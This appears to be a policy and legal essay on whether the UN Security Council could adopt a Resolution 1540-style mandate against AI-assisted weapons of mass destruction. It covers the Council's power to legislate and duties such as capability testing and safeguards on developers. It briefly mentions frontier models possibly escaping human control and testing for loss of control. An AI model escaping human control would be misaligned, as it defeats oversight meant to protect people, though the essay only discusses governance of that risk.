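# A Security Council Resolution Modelled on Resolution 1540 to Prevent AI-Enabled Weapons of Mass Destruction

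## What Resolution 1540 does and why it is proposed as a model for AI

On 28 April 2004 the United Nations Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors. Diplomats usually mean these three kinds of weapon when they refer to weapons of mass destruction (WMD). The resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or entity that does not act under the lawful authority of a state in the activities concerned. Terrorist groups and smugglers are the usual examples, but an unlicensed private laboratory would also qualify. The resolution became binding on all states after a vote by the Council's fifteen members, without a treaty conference or ratification by national parliaments.

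A few writers have since argued that the Council should do something similar for artificial intelligence. The worry most relevant to WMD is that AI systems can supply expert help to small groups, whose lack of expertise has helped keep them from making such weapons. A resolution modelled on 1540 would oblige every state, including the many that build no advanced AI, to control AI capabilities that give material help towards a WMD.

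### How the Council binds states

The Security Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a seat, elects the other ten for two-year terms. A resolution on a substantive matter passes if at least nine members vote for it and no permanent member vetoes it by voting against it. An abstention is not a veto, so a permanent member that dislikes a resolution can let it pass without endorsing it.

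The Council's authority comes from the UN Charter, a treaty that every member state has accepted. The research organisation Security Council Report explains in *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) that, under Article 24, member states give the Council primary responsibility for peace and security and agree that it acts on their behalf. Under Article 25 they agree to carry out its decisions. The Council's strongest powers are in Chapter VII. To use them, it must first find, under Article 39, that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. It may then order measures short of force, such as sanctions, or authorise force. Security Council Report describes findings under Article 39 as more political than strictly legal, and notes that the Council has treated public health emergencies as within its remit.

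Even in a Chapter VII resolution, only some provisions are legally binding, depending largely on the verb that begins each numbered operative paragraph. "Decides" normally creates a legal duty, while "calls upon", "invites" and "recognizes" normally don't. Negotiators will therefore spend days on the choice of a single verb.

A treaty, by contrast, binds only the states that ratify it, often with a vote in parliament, after negotiating and signing it. Many treaties also let a party leave. Every UN member votes on General Assembly resolutions, but on questions of security the Assembly can only make recommendations, which governments can ignore without breaking the law. Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes two such resolutions, which call on member states to work together to identify the dangers of military AI.

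### The forerunner: Resolution 1373

For most of its history, the Council used Chapter VII against a particular country or in a particular crisis. On 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington, it adopted Resolution 1373, which obliged all states, with no end date, to criminalise the financing of terrorism, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them support and safe haven. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), a UN News account of the Council's meeting on the 25th anniversary of the attacks, traces the Council's whole counter-terrorism machinery to this resolution, including the Counter-Terrorism Committee to which states report. Lawyers call such general, open-ended duties Council legislation, and some doubt that the Charter allows it. Resolution 1540 applied the same method to weapons less than three years later.

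### Resolution 1540, paragraph by paragraph

According to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, President George W. Bush told the General Assembly in 2003 that the United States would seek a resolution to criminalise the proliferation of WMD by non-state actors, and an American draft then circulated among the permanent members for months before the elected members saw it. The draft was meant to fill a gap left by the main weapons treaties (the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty), which are chiefly bargains between states and do not bind states that never joined.

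UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) rests on a finding in its preamble that the spread of all three kinds of weapon, and of the systems that deliver them, "constitutes a threat to international peace and security". The finding covers a type of activity wherever it happens, and the Council pointed to no particular incident.

Paragraph 1 bars states from helping, in any way, non-state actors that try to develop, make, obtain, possess, transport, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. A state can comply without taking any action.

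Paragraph 2 requires every state to adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" that prohibit any non-state actor from engaging in roughly the same activities, "in particular for terrorist purposes". The laws must also cover attempts, complicity, assistance and financing. States act "in accordance with their national procedures", so a parliament must still pass a statute even though the state is already obliged to have one. The Council did not define "appropriate" or "effective", which in practice lets each government judge first whether its own law is good enough.

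Paragraph 3 is the longest and the most practical, and anyone who wants to adapt the resolution to AI has to start from it. States must establish domestic controls over the weapons, their means of delivery and "related materials". A note to the resolution defines these last as materials, equipment and technology which could serve to design, develop, produce or use the weapons, provided that a relevant treaty or multilateral arrangement covers them or a national control list includes them. The UN Security Council then set out four kinds of control:

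- measures to account for such items and secure them in production, use, storage and transport;
- physical protection;
- border controls and policing against illicit trafficking and brokering;
- controls on export, transit, trans-shipment and re-export, including the financing and transport that go with them, checks on the end user, and penalties.

If a public laboratory keeps samples of a dangerous pathogen, paragraph 3 requires its government to have rules for keeping an inventory of the samples and locking them up. The government also needs customs officers who can recognise a suspicious parcel and a licensing office that checks who the foreign buyer is. The Council did not specify how many officers are needed or which pathogens the rules must cover.

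Paragraph 4 set up a committee of all fifteen Council members, now known as the 1540 Committee, to report to the Council on how states carry out the resolution. The Council *decided* to create the committee but only *called upon* states to send it a first report within six months. Paragraph 4 does not give the committee a right to carry out inspections inside countries. The committee was originally set up for two years at most, but the Council has renewed it ever since. Its current mandate runs until 30 November 2032, according to *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a summary by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). UNODA helps states to draw up voluntary implementation plans and hold peer reviews.

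In paragraph 5 the Council decided that none of these obligations may conflict with or alter the rights and obligations of parties to the three weapons treaties, or the responsibilities of the two inspection bodies, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Without this clause, the Council's fifteen members would have seemed to be amending treaties that well over a hundred other governments had negotiated.

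The remaining paragraphs are less demanding. The Council called upon states to develop national control lists when necessary (6) and invited states that can help to assist those that lack the laws, experience or money (7). It also called for wider membership of the treaties and work with industry (8), dialogue (9) and cooperation against trafficking (10). It said it intended to monitor implementation and take further decisions if needed (11), and it kept the matter on its agenda (12).

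The resolution is barely two pages long and has no technical annex, which is much of its appeal as a template. The Council specified the result it wanted and left the details to national law, so a new resolution could in principle name a different danger and keep the structure. Before the AI proposals, Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* studied the resolution for lessons on putting international norms for cyberspace into practice.

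### What the existing text already covers

Resolution 1540 does not mention AI, but paragraph 2 still covers a terrorist cell that develops a biological weapon with a chatbot's help, because the prohibition applies whatever tools the cell uses. It is less clear whether the resolution covers a company that trains and releases a model capable of giving that help. The company might be "assisting" only in a sense that most criminal courts would reject, since it neither knows the user nor shares the user's aim. Paragraph 3 could apply to the company if the model counted as related technology, but that depends on somebody putting such models on a control list.

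Resolution 1540's controls are also hard to apply to AI, because accounting, storage, physical protection and customs checks suit physical goods. Nicolini, in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, observes that nobody can secure an AI model the way a state secures fissile material or nerve agents, since people can copy, transfer or leak it around the world at very little cost. The problem is greatest for open-weight models, because anyone can download and run their trained parameters, and an export licence cannot control a file that is already public.

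### What AI could add to the risk

Official concern centres on biology. Security Council Report, drawing on two reports that the UN Secretary-General issued in mid-2025, records warnings that AI could lower the cost and expertise needed to develop biological weapons. It also records warnings that AI tools in biology, despite their medical promise, may help state and non-state actors acquire relevant materials and information. Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that France made a broader version of this argument at the Council in September 2026, saying that AI makes dual-use expertise (knowledge with peaceful or harmful uses) more accessible in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres told the Council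 on 24 November 2026 that AI capabilities now within reach of states and armed groups can amplify risks in the life sciences.

Tests of particular models come closer than such warnings to showing what AI can do now, and their results have changed quickly. At the end of 2023 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, rated the WMD risk from its models as low, meaning they offered information comparable to what a search engine would find. That rating, now out of date, is the main capability assessment in the literature that proposes extending Resolution 1540. In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because, after testing, it could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Two months later OpenAI placed its ChatGPT agent in the "High"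 category for biology and chemistry. It said this was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence that the system could enable a novice to cause severe harm.

So two leading developers that had offered reassurance could no longer give it about eighteen months later. This does not demonstrate that AI has put a biological weapon within a novice's reach, but a government deciding whether to act would be unwise to wait for such a demonstration. Tests of this sort have known limits. They measure how much help a model gives, but making a weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. The developers also run most of the tests on their own products. *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Council in September 2026 that the company tests every model for dangerous capabilities in areas such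 as biology and publishes its risk reports. Publishing the reports is useful, but the company still chooses the tests.

AI affects the risk from nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to different degrees. Nuclear weapons require fissile material, which is scarce and which no language model can supply, so the controls in paragraph 3 of Resolution 1540 keep most of their value however good AI becomes at physics. The starting materials for biological weapons are far more widespread, so lack of knowledge and skill is a larger part of what prevents people from making them. An AI resolution that treated all three alike would mostly address biological weapons.

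### Who proposes what

Proposals for "a 1540 for AI" come from people with quite different aims, though they are often spoken of as a single campaign. Only some of these people have the Security Council's binding powers in mind.

Two academic papers do propose expanding Resolution 1540 itself. Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, argued that its scope should explicitly cover the influence of AI on the development and spread of WMD, with guidelines to help states apply the new provisions. Punzi notes that the Council already expressed concern about the use of rapid scientific and technological advances for proliferation in follow-up resolutions of 2016 and 2022. The paper distinguishes AI that controls the delivery of a weapon from AI that is itself a WMD. An autonomous system specially built to deliver a WMD already counts as a "means of delivery", so the existing duties apply to it.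 Dual-use AI, however, appears to Punzi to fall outside the resolution, because its provisions concern applications specifically intended for proliferation. This reading fits "means of delivery", which the Council limited to systems "specially designed for such use", better than it fits "related materials", which also include technology with innocent uses. The paper also greatly broadens the idea of a WMD to include generative AI that spreads political falsehoods. Few governments would accept a binding duty on that basis, and the spread of such falsehoods has little to do with keeping pathogens from terrorists.

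Nicolini proposes either updating Resolution 1540 to include AI or adopting a separate UN resolution on emerging technologies. Either option would be accompanied by closer work with the private sector, better monitoring and new definitions of the threat. However, the paper is mainly about AI-enabled weapons such as autonomous drones and loitering munitions, with the conflict in Libya as its case study. Nicolini sets aside the use of AI to enhance nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and treats AI as a threat of its own. The paper is therefore good support for the claim that a resolution from 2004 fits software badly, but much weaker support for a resolution against AI-enabled WMD.

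Amodei's proposal is closer to that target but vaguer about the means. He spoke by video link on 23 September 2026 at a meeting convened by France, the Council's first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists three areas where he asked states to cooperate. They could begin with narrow agreements that all countries can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. They could build evaluation and verification systems to assess the capabilities of frontier models and check each other's commitments. They could also adopt common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, along with notification of AI incidents that matter for global security.

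In these reports, he did not ask for a Chapter VII resolution, an amendment to Resolution 1540 or a treaty. A prohibition alone would change less law than it seems to, because parties to the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention have already renounced developing such weapons by any method, and paragraph 2 of Resolution 1540 already requires states to forbid non-state actors from doing so. The new elements would be duties on those who build and distribute the models, and the testing and verification that he listed separately. Others at the meeting were no more specific about the legal form. Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk*, reported that Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both wanted countries to set safeguards through the Council, while the United States rejected any new structure of global governance. Two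 months later, Guterres asked for a multilateral framework with independent oversight but did not specify a legal instrument either.

Proposed AI treaties have yet another aim. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a full draft, with articles and commentary, and it takes the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent. It would prevent anyone, including states, from creating AI far beyond human ability. AI help with biological weapons is not its main concern. As a treaty, it would bind only its parties, so it would require them to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to stop other states from building such a system. A Security Council resolution would avoid this problem because it can bind every UN member state. But it is poorly suited to so large a bargain, because each of the states with the most to give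 up either holds a veto or can look to a permanent member to use one on its behalf.

The Council could also act without imposing duties on states. Cleobury (2023), in *Barriers to New Arms Control Regulation on AI*, thought a comprehensive treaty on military AI unlikely and suggested that the leading states declare, alone or jointly, that humans will remain responsible for decisions. The Council could then endorse those declarations, lending them its authority.

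As of early December 2026, no state is publicly known to have tabled a draft AI resolution under Chapter VII. So far, the idea of such a mandate appears only in a few papers and can be inferred from a few speeches. The Council has discussed AI increasingly often since 2023 but has produced little in writing. Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* describes a joint statement of 31 December 2025 by Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece that recognises serious risks but takes no position on how to govern AI. Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* finds that the permanent members lack the consensus even to create a new AI agenda item or a dedicated subsidiary body, either of which would commit them to far less than a binding duty would.

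One argument for a Security Council resolution is speed, since the Council's fifteen members can agree on a text in months, while a treaty conference may take years. The resolution would also bind every state at once, including those that would never have joined a treaty. Parliaments would not have to ratify it, although they would still have to pass the laws it called for. Critics answer that states with no vote on the rules may put little effort into carrying them out. Any permanent member can veto the text, including the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. A resolution that copied the monitoring arrangements set up under Resolution 1540 in 2004 would rely largely on what governments chose to report about themselves.

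## The Security Council's legal power to make rules for every state

The UN Charter neither expressly allows nor expressly forbids the Security Council to make general laws. The Council has made them in Resolutions 1373 and 1540, and a binding resolution on AI would depend on the same reading of the Charter, that the Council has this power. Lawyers have disputed that reading since 2001. Most of their arguments concern four articles, which together set out how the Council's response to a threat becomes a legal duty for states.

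### From a threat to a duty

The Charter's drafters did not define "threat to the peace", the key phrase in Article 39. The General Assembly agreed on a definition of aggression in 1974 but has never agreed on one for threats to the peace. Lawyers therefore credit the Council with wide discretion, according to Ahlström's *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*, an appendix to the 2007 yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. The legal scholar Hinojosa Martínez lists civil wars, ethnic cleansing, terrorism and a coup against an elected president among the things the Council has treated as threats.

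Once the Council has made its finding, Article 41 lets it choose measures short of armed force. The article's examples, written in 1945, include cutting trade, rail, postal and radio links and breaking off diplomatic relations. Ordering every government to have a criminal law passed is very different, but the list opens with the words "these may include", and the best-known ruling on the point treats it as open. Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb on trial for war crimes, argued that the Council had no power to create the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) that was trying him. In the ICTY's *Decision on the Defence Motion for Interlocutory Appeal on Jurisdiction* (1995), usually called *Tadić*, the appeal judges, who were ruling on the existence of their own court, held that the examples were only illustrations and that Article 41 covered the creation of a court.

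Article 42 deals separately with force. The Council rarely names the article it is using, and Resolution 1540 cited only Chapter VII as a whole, so some governments feared that it would authorise military action. *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst, 2004) records Britain's reply that any enforcement would need a new Council decision. A state that ignored an AI resolution in the same form would be breaking international law, but the resolution would not authorise anyone to bomb that state's data centres.

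Article 25 of the UN Charter requires member states to carry out the Security Council's decisions, including those made outside Chapter VII. In 1970 the Council declared South Africa's continued presence in Namibia illegal, without invoking Chapter VII, and later asked the International Court of Justice what this meant for other states. In *Namibia (S.W. Africa) (Advisory Opinion)* (1971), the court held that Article 25 covers the Council's decisions generally. Whether a particular text binds states depends on its wording, the discussions that led to it and the Charter provisions it invokes.

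However, the article requires members to carry out decisions "in accordance with the present Charter". If that phrase applies to the decisions themselves, states must obey only those within the Council's powers. Ahlström reports that some lawyers reject this reading because it would let any government excuse itself by declaring a resolution unlawful. No court routinely reviews resolutions, and Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst conclude that governments must treat a resolution as valid unless the International Court of Justice hears a case and rules otherwise.

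Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a state's Charter obligations prevail over its obligations under other treaties. If a government had promised a trading partner free trade in software and the Council then ordered all states to license exports of certain AI models, the government would have to follow the Council's order. This priority is why paragraph 5 of Resolution 1540 matters so much. In that paragraph, the Council protected the three weapons treaties by giving up the precedence that its resolution would otherwise have had over them. Article 103 covers only international agreements, so a national court could still strike down a licensing law that violated the country's constitution, and the state would then be in breach of its duty to the UN.

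### General duties with no end date

Before 2001, the Council had already administered territories, drawn borders, set up criminal tribunals and ruled on compensation. Marschik (2005) argues in *The Security Council as World Legislator* that these measures were all tied to a conflict in a particular territory. Even Resolution 687 of 1991, which was as detailed as a peace treaty, concerned only Iraq and Kuwait. Resolutions 1373 and 1540 were not tied to a conflict in any particular territory.

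They also have no natural end. Sanctions against a government can stop when it complies, but no event ends a duty to criminalise the financing of terrorism. The Council could repeal that duty only by passing another resolution, which any permanent member could veto, whereas a parliament can repeal a law by majority vote. A mistake in a permanent AI mandate could therefore remain in force after the technology it was written for is obsolete.

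Paul Szasz, a former UN lawyer, wrote in "The Security Council Starts Legislating" (2002) that the Council had begun to legislate, and he welcomed this as a useful tool if the Council used it prudently. Talmon (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislature*, said it was revolutionary to describe the Council as a legislator, because lawyers had long assumed that the world had no legislature.

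Resolution 1373's duties to freeze terrorists' assets and criminalise their funding came largely from a 1999 convention that the General Assembly had adopted without a vote but that had not yet entered into force. The Council was therefore imposing on every state rules whose substance governments had already negotiated. Resolution 1540 had less to draw on, but it could take its vocabulary from the weapons treaties and export control lists. No comparable treaty covers dangerous AI capabilities, so the Council would have to write more of the content of an AI resolution itself.

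### The argument for Council legislation

The literature often confuses whether the Council has the legal power to legislate with whether it should, as Ezra complains in a study of the Council's "global legislation". The argument that it has this power has three premises.

The first premise is that a general phenomenon can be a threat to the peace. Article 39 refers to "any threat" and does not require the threat to have a place or a date. Ahlström therefore doubts that Resolution 1540 is *ultra vires* (beyond the Council's legal powers) merely because its target is generic. The supposed requirement of a specific situation comes from the Council's earlier practice, which can change. Hinojosa Martínez quotes another argument for the same conclusion. Few would deny that the Council could order one country to improve its counter-terrorism laws if their weakness endangered peace, so it seems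 odd that the Council could not give every country the same order when the danger is global.

The next argument is that Article 41's list of measures is open, so if the Council may create a criminal court, it may also require national legislation, since the article mentions neither. *Tadić* supports the power to create a court better than the power to require legislation. The Yugoslav tribunal dealt with one war, and although all states had to cooperate with it, the Council was not setting indefinite rules for how they regulate their own citizens. Ahlström reads too much into the ruling when he cites it as approval for general obligations.

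The last premise is that states have accepted the practice. Their acceptance can matter legally because the way UN members apply the Charter over time helps determine its meaning. The standard example is the rule on abstentions. Article 27 requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, which sounds like five votes in favour, but the Council has long allowed resolutions to pass when a permanent member abstains. In *Namibia*, the International Court of Justice upheld that practice because members had generally accepted it.

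Acceptance of Council legislation is harder to measure. Some states objected in 2004 that the Council was taking over the work of treaty-makers, but Hinojosa Martínez finds that a majority accepted a legislative role in exceptional and urgent cases. The Council then legislated again, notably on foreign terrorist fighters in Resolution 2178, which had 103 co-sponsors, and Resolution 2396. Van den Herik's chapter in *The UN Security Council* (Cai, van den Herik and colleagues, 2024) observes that this later practice has muted the claim that the Council lacks the power to legislate.

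Ahlström proposed the tougher test of whether states do what the resolution requires. Two years after Resolution 1540, about a third of UN members had not sent a first report. Most were developing countries that may have lacked the staff to report rather than the will, so their silence does not prove that they rejected the Council's authority. Still, the figure shows that a state's formal acceptance is a poor guide to its conduct. The acceptance that Hinojosa Martínez describes was also conditional on urgency, which supporters of an AI resolution would have to demonstrate again.

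### The argument against it

The opposing argument starts from the Council's purpose. In a dissent from the *Namibia* opinion, the British judge Gerald Fitzmaurice wrote that states had set it up "to keep the peace, not to change the world order". On this view, the Council is an executive body with emergency powers. It may respond to a particular crisis, and may even order particular states to act, but making general rules for every state is not its role.

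Matthew Happold argued in a 2003 article on Resolution 1373 that the Council may use Chapter VII only in response to a specific situation. He cited Article 26, which gives the Council the task of drawing up plans for regulating armaments and submitting them to the member states. He reasoned that if the Council can only propose general rules on arms, where it has an explicit mandate, it can hardly impose general rules on other subjects. In 1951 the jurist Hans Kelsen had suggested that the Council could get around this limit by declaring that ignoring its plans was itself a threat to the peace. Hinojosa Martínez argues that Article 26 prevents the Council from forcing a general disarmament scheme on states, even by Kelsen's route, but that it cannot prove the Council may never legislate, because it concerns only armaments.

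Resolution 1540 largely avoids this objection because the Council left states' own arsenals alone and aimed its prohibitions at non-state actors. A resolution on AI could avoid it in the same way. But if it limited the AI systems armed forces may build, it would face serious obstacles in Article 26 and in the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, which held that states are subject only to the limits on armaments they have accepted.

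Another objection is that Council legislation lacks the consent that gives treaties their force. Defenders reply that every member consented in advance by ratifying the Charter, including Article 25. Hinojosa Martínez points out that this reply works only if the Charter gave the Council the power to legislate, which is the point in dispute. The records of the Charter's drafting do not settle the dispute. The drafters considered and rejected giving the General Assembly power to legislate, but they did not discuss the question for the Council. One can infer either that nobody imagined the Council having such a power or that nobody wished to limit the Council.

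The objection is stronger because fifteen states decide for the other 178, and the permanent members can block any rule that would inconvenience them. The Council's rules will therefore tend to cover activities that those members are content to see restricted. Even *Tadić* helps the critics, because the judges accepted that the UN has no legislature in the technical sense. But they also found no clear separation of legislative and executive powers in the UN's structure, and both sides have since quoted the passage.

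*"Legislative Power" of the United Nations Security Council* (Wang, 2025) denies that the Council has acquired legislative power and argues that international politics now rules out its expansion. Wang still considers Resolutions 1373 and 1540 binding, because the Council misused a power it had, which is a lesser fault than using one it lacked. Wang also finds that the Council has largely stopped passing such resolutions over the past decade. The record supports this finding less well than the political climate does, since Resolution 2396 dates from 2017 and the Council required new national laws on terrorist financing as recently as 2019.

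The critics are probably right about what the founders expected, but they have had less success in showing that states may ignore the Council's rules. In a 1962 opinion on UN expenses, the International Court of Justice presumed that UN action is within the organisation's powers when it appears suited to the organisation's purposes, and no international court has struck down Resolution 1373 or 1540. If the Council issued an AI mandate, Talmon and Wang would give governments much the same practical advice, which is to comply.

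### What the Council may not do

The judges in *Namibia* and *Tadić* read the Council's powers broadly, but in both cases they named a limit. In *Namibia*, the International Court of Justice endorsed a 1947 statement that members had given the Council powers to match its responsibility, subject to the purposes and principles in Chapter I of the Charter. These include self-determination, respect for human rights and the sovereign equality of states. In *Tadić*, the ICTY judges applied the same limit to findings under Article 39 and said that nothing in the Charter makes the Council "unbound by law".

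Peremptory norms also limit the Council's power. These are rules, such as the bans on genocide, slavery and torture, that no state or treaty may set aside, so Article 103 cannot override them. When the UN's International Law Commission drafted conclusions on these norms, all five permanent members objected to a reference to the Council, according to van den Herik's chapter in the volume by Cai and colleagues. They feared that states would unilaterally declare resolutions void. The Commission kept the reference in its commentary but not in the conclusion itself, and added procedures meant to discourage such unilateral declarations.

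Talmon and other lawyers who accept Council legislation add a limit of proportionality, under which a duty should be no heavier than the threat requires. This limit is the most likely to matter for AI, because many AI rules could burden ordinary research and publishing for a small gain in safety, while very few would breach the ban on slavery. It is also the vaguest limit, and the Council is the first to judge whether it has complied. Van den Herik thinks the Council may already have overstepped its mandate in its counter-terrorism resolutions, but those resolutions still have legal effect.

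Opinio Juris' *Legislator of Last Resort* (2007) defends Council legislation against proliferation on the grounds that the subject is carefully delimited and closely tied to peace and security, and that imposing the same duties on every state respects their formal equality. The narrower an AI resolution is, the more easily the same defence applies to it.

### Three findings the Council might make about AI

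*Aware but Unwired*, a September 2026 paper from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, lists Article 39 among five gaps in the Council's handling of AI. It says that what AI means for deciding whether a threat to the peace exists remains "underdeveloped", and asks for clarification. It argues that the founders designed the Council for identifiable actors and attributable conduct, whereas AI-enabled conflict involves private companies, opaque systems and disputed responsibility. This is a fair concern for findings about cyberattacks and algorithmic targeting, but it applies less to a finding about WMD in the hands of non-state actors, because the Council made one in Resolution 1540 without identifying a culprit.

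**AI-assisted acquisition of WMD by non-state actors is a threat to the peace.** This finding is by far the easiest to defend. The preamble of Resolution 1540 already covers proliferation by anyone and by any method, so strictly the Council would be applying an old finding to a new method. The Council had said much the same about proliferation in a presidential statement in January 1992, twelve years before Resolution 1540. Nearly every government condemns the harm, and the finding passes the test of a clearly defined subject close to the Council's core work.

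The Council would have weaker evidence of a threat from AI than it had for Resolution 1540 in 2004. It could then point to real events, including the Aum Shinrikyo sect's nerve agent attacks in Japan and the nuclear smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan. For AI it would rely more on developers' tests and official warnings. But a threat is enough under Article 39, and a Council that had to wait for a successful attack could not prevent it. The weaker evidence bears more on proportionality, and so on how heavy the duties may be. The finding of a threat would also support only duties that plausibly make weapons of mass destruction harder to acquire, so a general licensing scheme for chatbots would need another basis.

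The Council could find that certain AI capabilities are a threat to the peace, such as a model's ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen more dangerous. Its discretion is probably wide enough for this, but the threat would then lie in a tool, and much the same tool may help to design a vaccine. The Council would have to specify which capabilities it meant, and only a new resolution could amend the text, even though capabilities change quickly. Read literally, the finding would also cover the permanent members' own government laboratories.

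The Council has little need to go this far. In Resolution 1540 it required controls on "related materials" without declaring fermenters or centrifuges to be threats. A resolution could control AI capabilities in the same way, because of what they help people do.

**Frontier AI development as such is a threat to the peace.** This finding would cover building the most capable general-purpose models, whatever anyone used them for. Article 39 does not plainly rule it out. The lack of a hostile actor does not rule it out either, since the Council found in 2014 that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was a threat to international peace and security. People who believe that such models could escape human control, with catastrophic results, will consider this the most important of the three findings.

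It is nevertheless the hardest to defend. The finding would call a large, lawful industry, concentrated in the United States and China, a danger to peace based on forecasts that experts disagree about. Van den Herik warns that generic findings can lead to equally generic measures, and a threat this broad would place almost no limit on what the Council could order. Climate change is the nearest precedent. Many governments agree that it endangers security, but in 2007 the large group of developing countries argued that the subject belonged to other UN bodies, and in 2021 Russia, China and India still opposed treating it as a general theme in the Council. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) found members also divided over what role the Council should have on AI.

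If negotiators could not agree that AI "constitutes" a threat, they might borrow the milder wording of the Council's 2020 resolution on COVID-19, which described the pandemic as "likely to endanger" peace and security. That phrase comes from the Charter's chapter on the peaceful settlement of disputes and is not an Article 39 finding. After *Namibia*, the Council could still try to bind states through Article 25 alone, but any reluctant government would then have a respectable legal argument for doing nothing.

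## What a resolution on AI-enabled weapons would require

A finding that AI-assisted acquisition of WMD by non-state actors threatens the peace could support six duties for states:

- refuse state support to non-state actors who seek AI help towards WMD;
- make it a crime to use or supply AI for that purpose;
- have developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and keep safeguards on them;
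- have them protect the models from theft;
- control the step from a digital design to physical material;
- collect reports of incidents.

The criminal offence and the ban on support would come almost directly from Resolution 1540. For most of the rest, the Council could borrow from AI laws that a few governments have recently passed.

### The laws a drafter could borrow from

The most detailed is the European Union's AI Act. Its strictest rules on models apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly those that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service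 keeps up to date, notes that legislators amended the Act in 2026 and that it will take full effect only in 2028. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of that code that covers WMD.

The United States has no comparable federal statute, but three states have passed laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act places similar duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds annual independent audits from 2028.

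China relies on narrower rules. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public generative AI services that could sway opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Those rules mostly concern content. A voluntary national framework from September 2025 lists the loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons among the risks of AI, but in November 2026 the government was still promising to speed up AI legislation.

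Most other countries have few AI developers and no law of this kind. A resolution would require the most change from these countries, which would have the fewest people to carry it out.

### Prohibitions on governments and individuals

A ban on state support could copy paragraph 1 of Resolution 1540 and list forms of support such as access to a government model, computing time, specialised training data or help from state engineers. Parliaments would need to pass little legislation, because a government could comply by instructing its ministries, laboratories and state-owned data centres not to provide such support, and by checking who receives publicly funded computing time. The AI laws contain no such ban because they regulate companies.

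The main drafting problem is whether to prohibit support that a state gives unknowingly. Paragraph 1 forbids "any form of support" and does not require that the state know whom it is helping. A government that released an open-weight model for schools and farmers might therefore break the rule if a terrorist downloaded it. Adding "knowingly" would solve this, but it would also give an excuse to governments that choose to avoid finding out whom they are helping.

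Because paragraph 2 already covers the terrorist who uses AI, a new crime would matter mainly for suppliers. A legislature would have to define the prohibited conduct, such as stripping the safeguards from a model or selling access to one, and decide what the supplier must have known or intended. Requiring proof that the supplier intended to help build a weapon would put almost no innocent people at risk, but very few suppliers would be guilty. A recklessness standard would also cover a company that released a model after its own tests had shown serious danger. A negligence standard would extend to a student who posted a modified model without testing it, which seems too harsh for so grave an offence.

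American federal law has had a close precedent since 1999. It is a crime to teach or distribute information about making a WMD if the person intends the information to be used in a violent federal crime, or knows that the recipient intends to use it in one. The EU's AI Act and the Californian and New York laws instead rely on financial penalties against companies.

### Duties on developers

A law on testing must specify who tests, when, for what, and what happens after a bad result, and EU law goes furthest in doing so. *Article 55* of the EU AI Act obliges providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk, and the European Commission's code lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks among the risks every signatory must examine. Before release, the company must test the model at least as skilfully as likely misusers could, and should normally bring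 in independent evaluators too. Testers need access to the version with the fewest safeguards to learn what the model could do if someone removed its protections. Under the code, 20 business days is enough for most such tests. If the risk fails the criteria the company set in advance, the company must add safeguards, restrict the model or withhold it.

Typical safeguards include filtering a model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse dangerous requests, and limiting access to vetted users. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats refusal training as a well-defined technical problem, but counts checking customers' information and coordinating governments among the "wicked" problems, which are open-ended and have no purely technical fix. A resolution that required "safeguards" without further detail would probably lead to plenty of refusal training and much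 less checking of customers.

The American state laws require less than the EU does. A large developer must publish how it assesses catastrophic risks and follow what it publishes, but it chooses the tests and thresholds itself. From 2028, Illinois will also require outside audits.

The Council could not simply copy the EU's approach, because few governments could staff it. The experts who chaired the code's drafting wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, and recommended much higher pay than usual to attract them. The resolution would need to let a country with no AI developers or testers accept test results from another government's institute.

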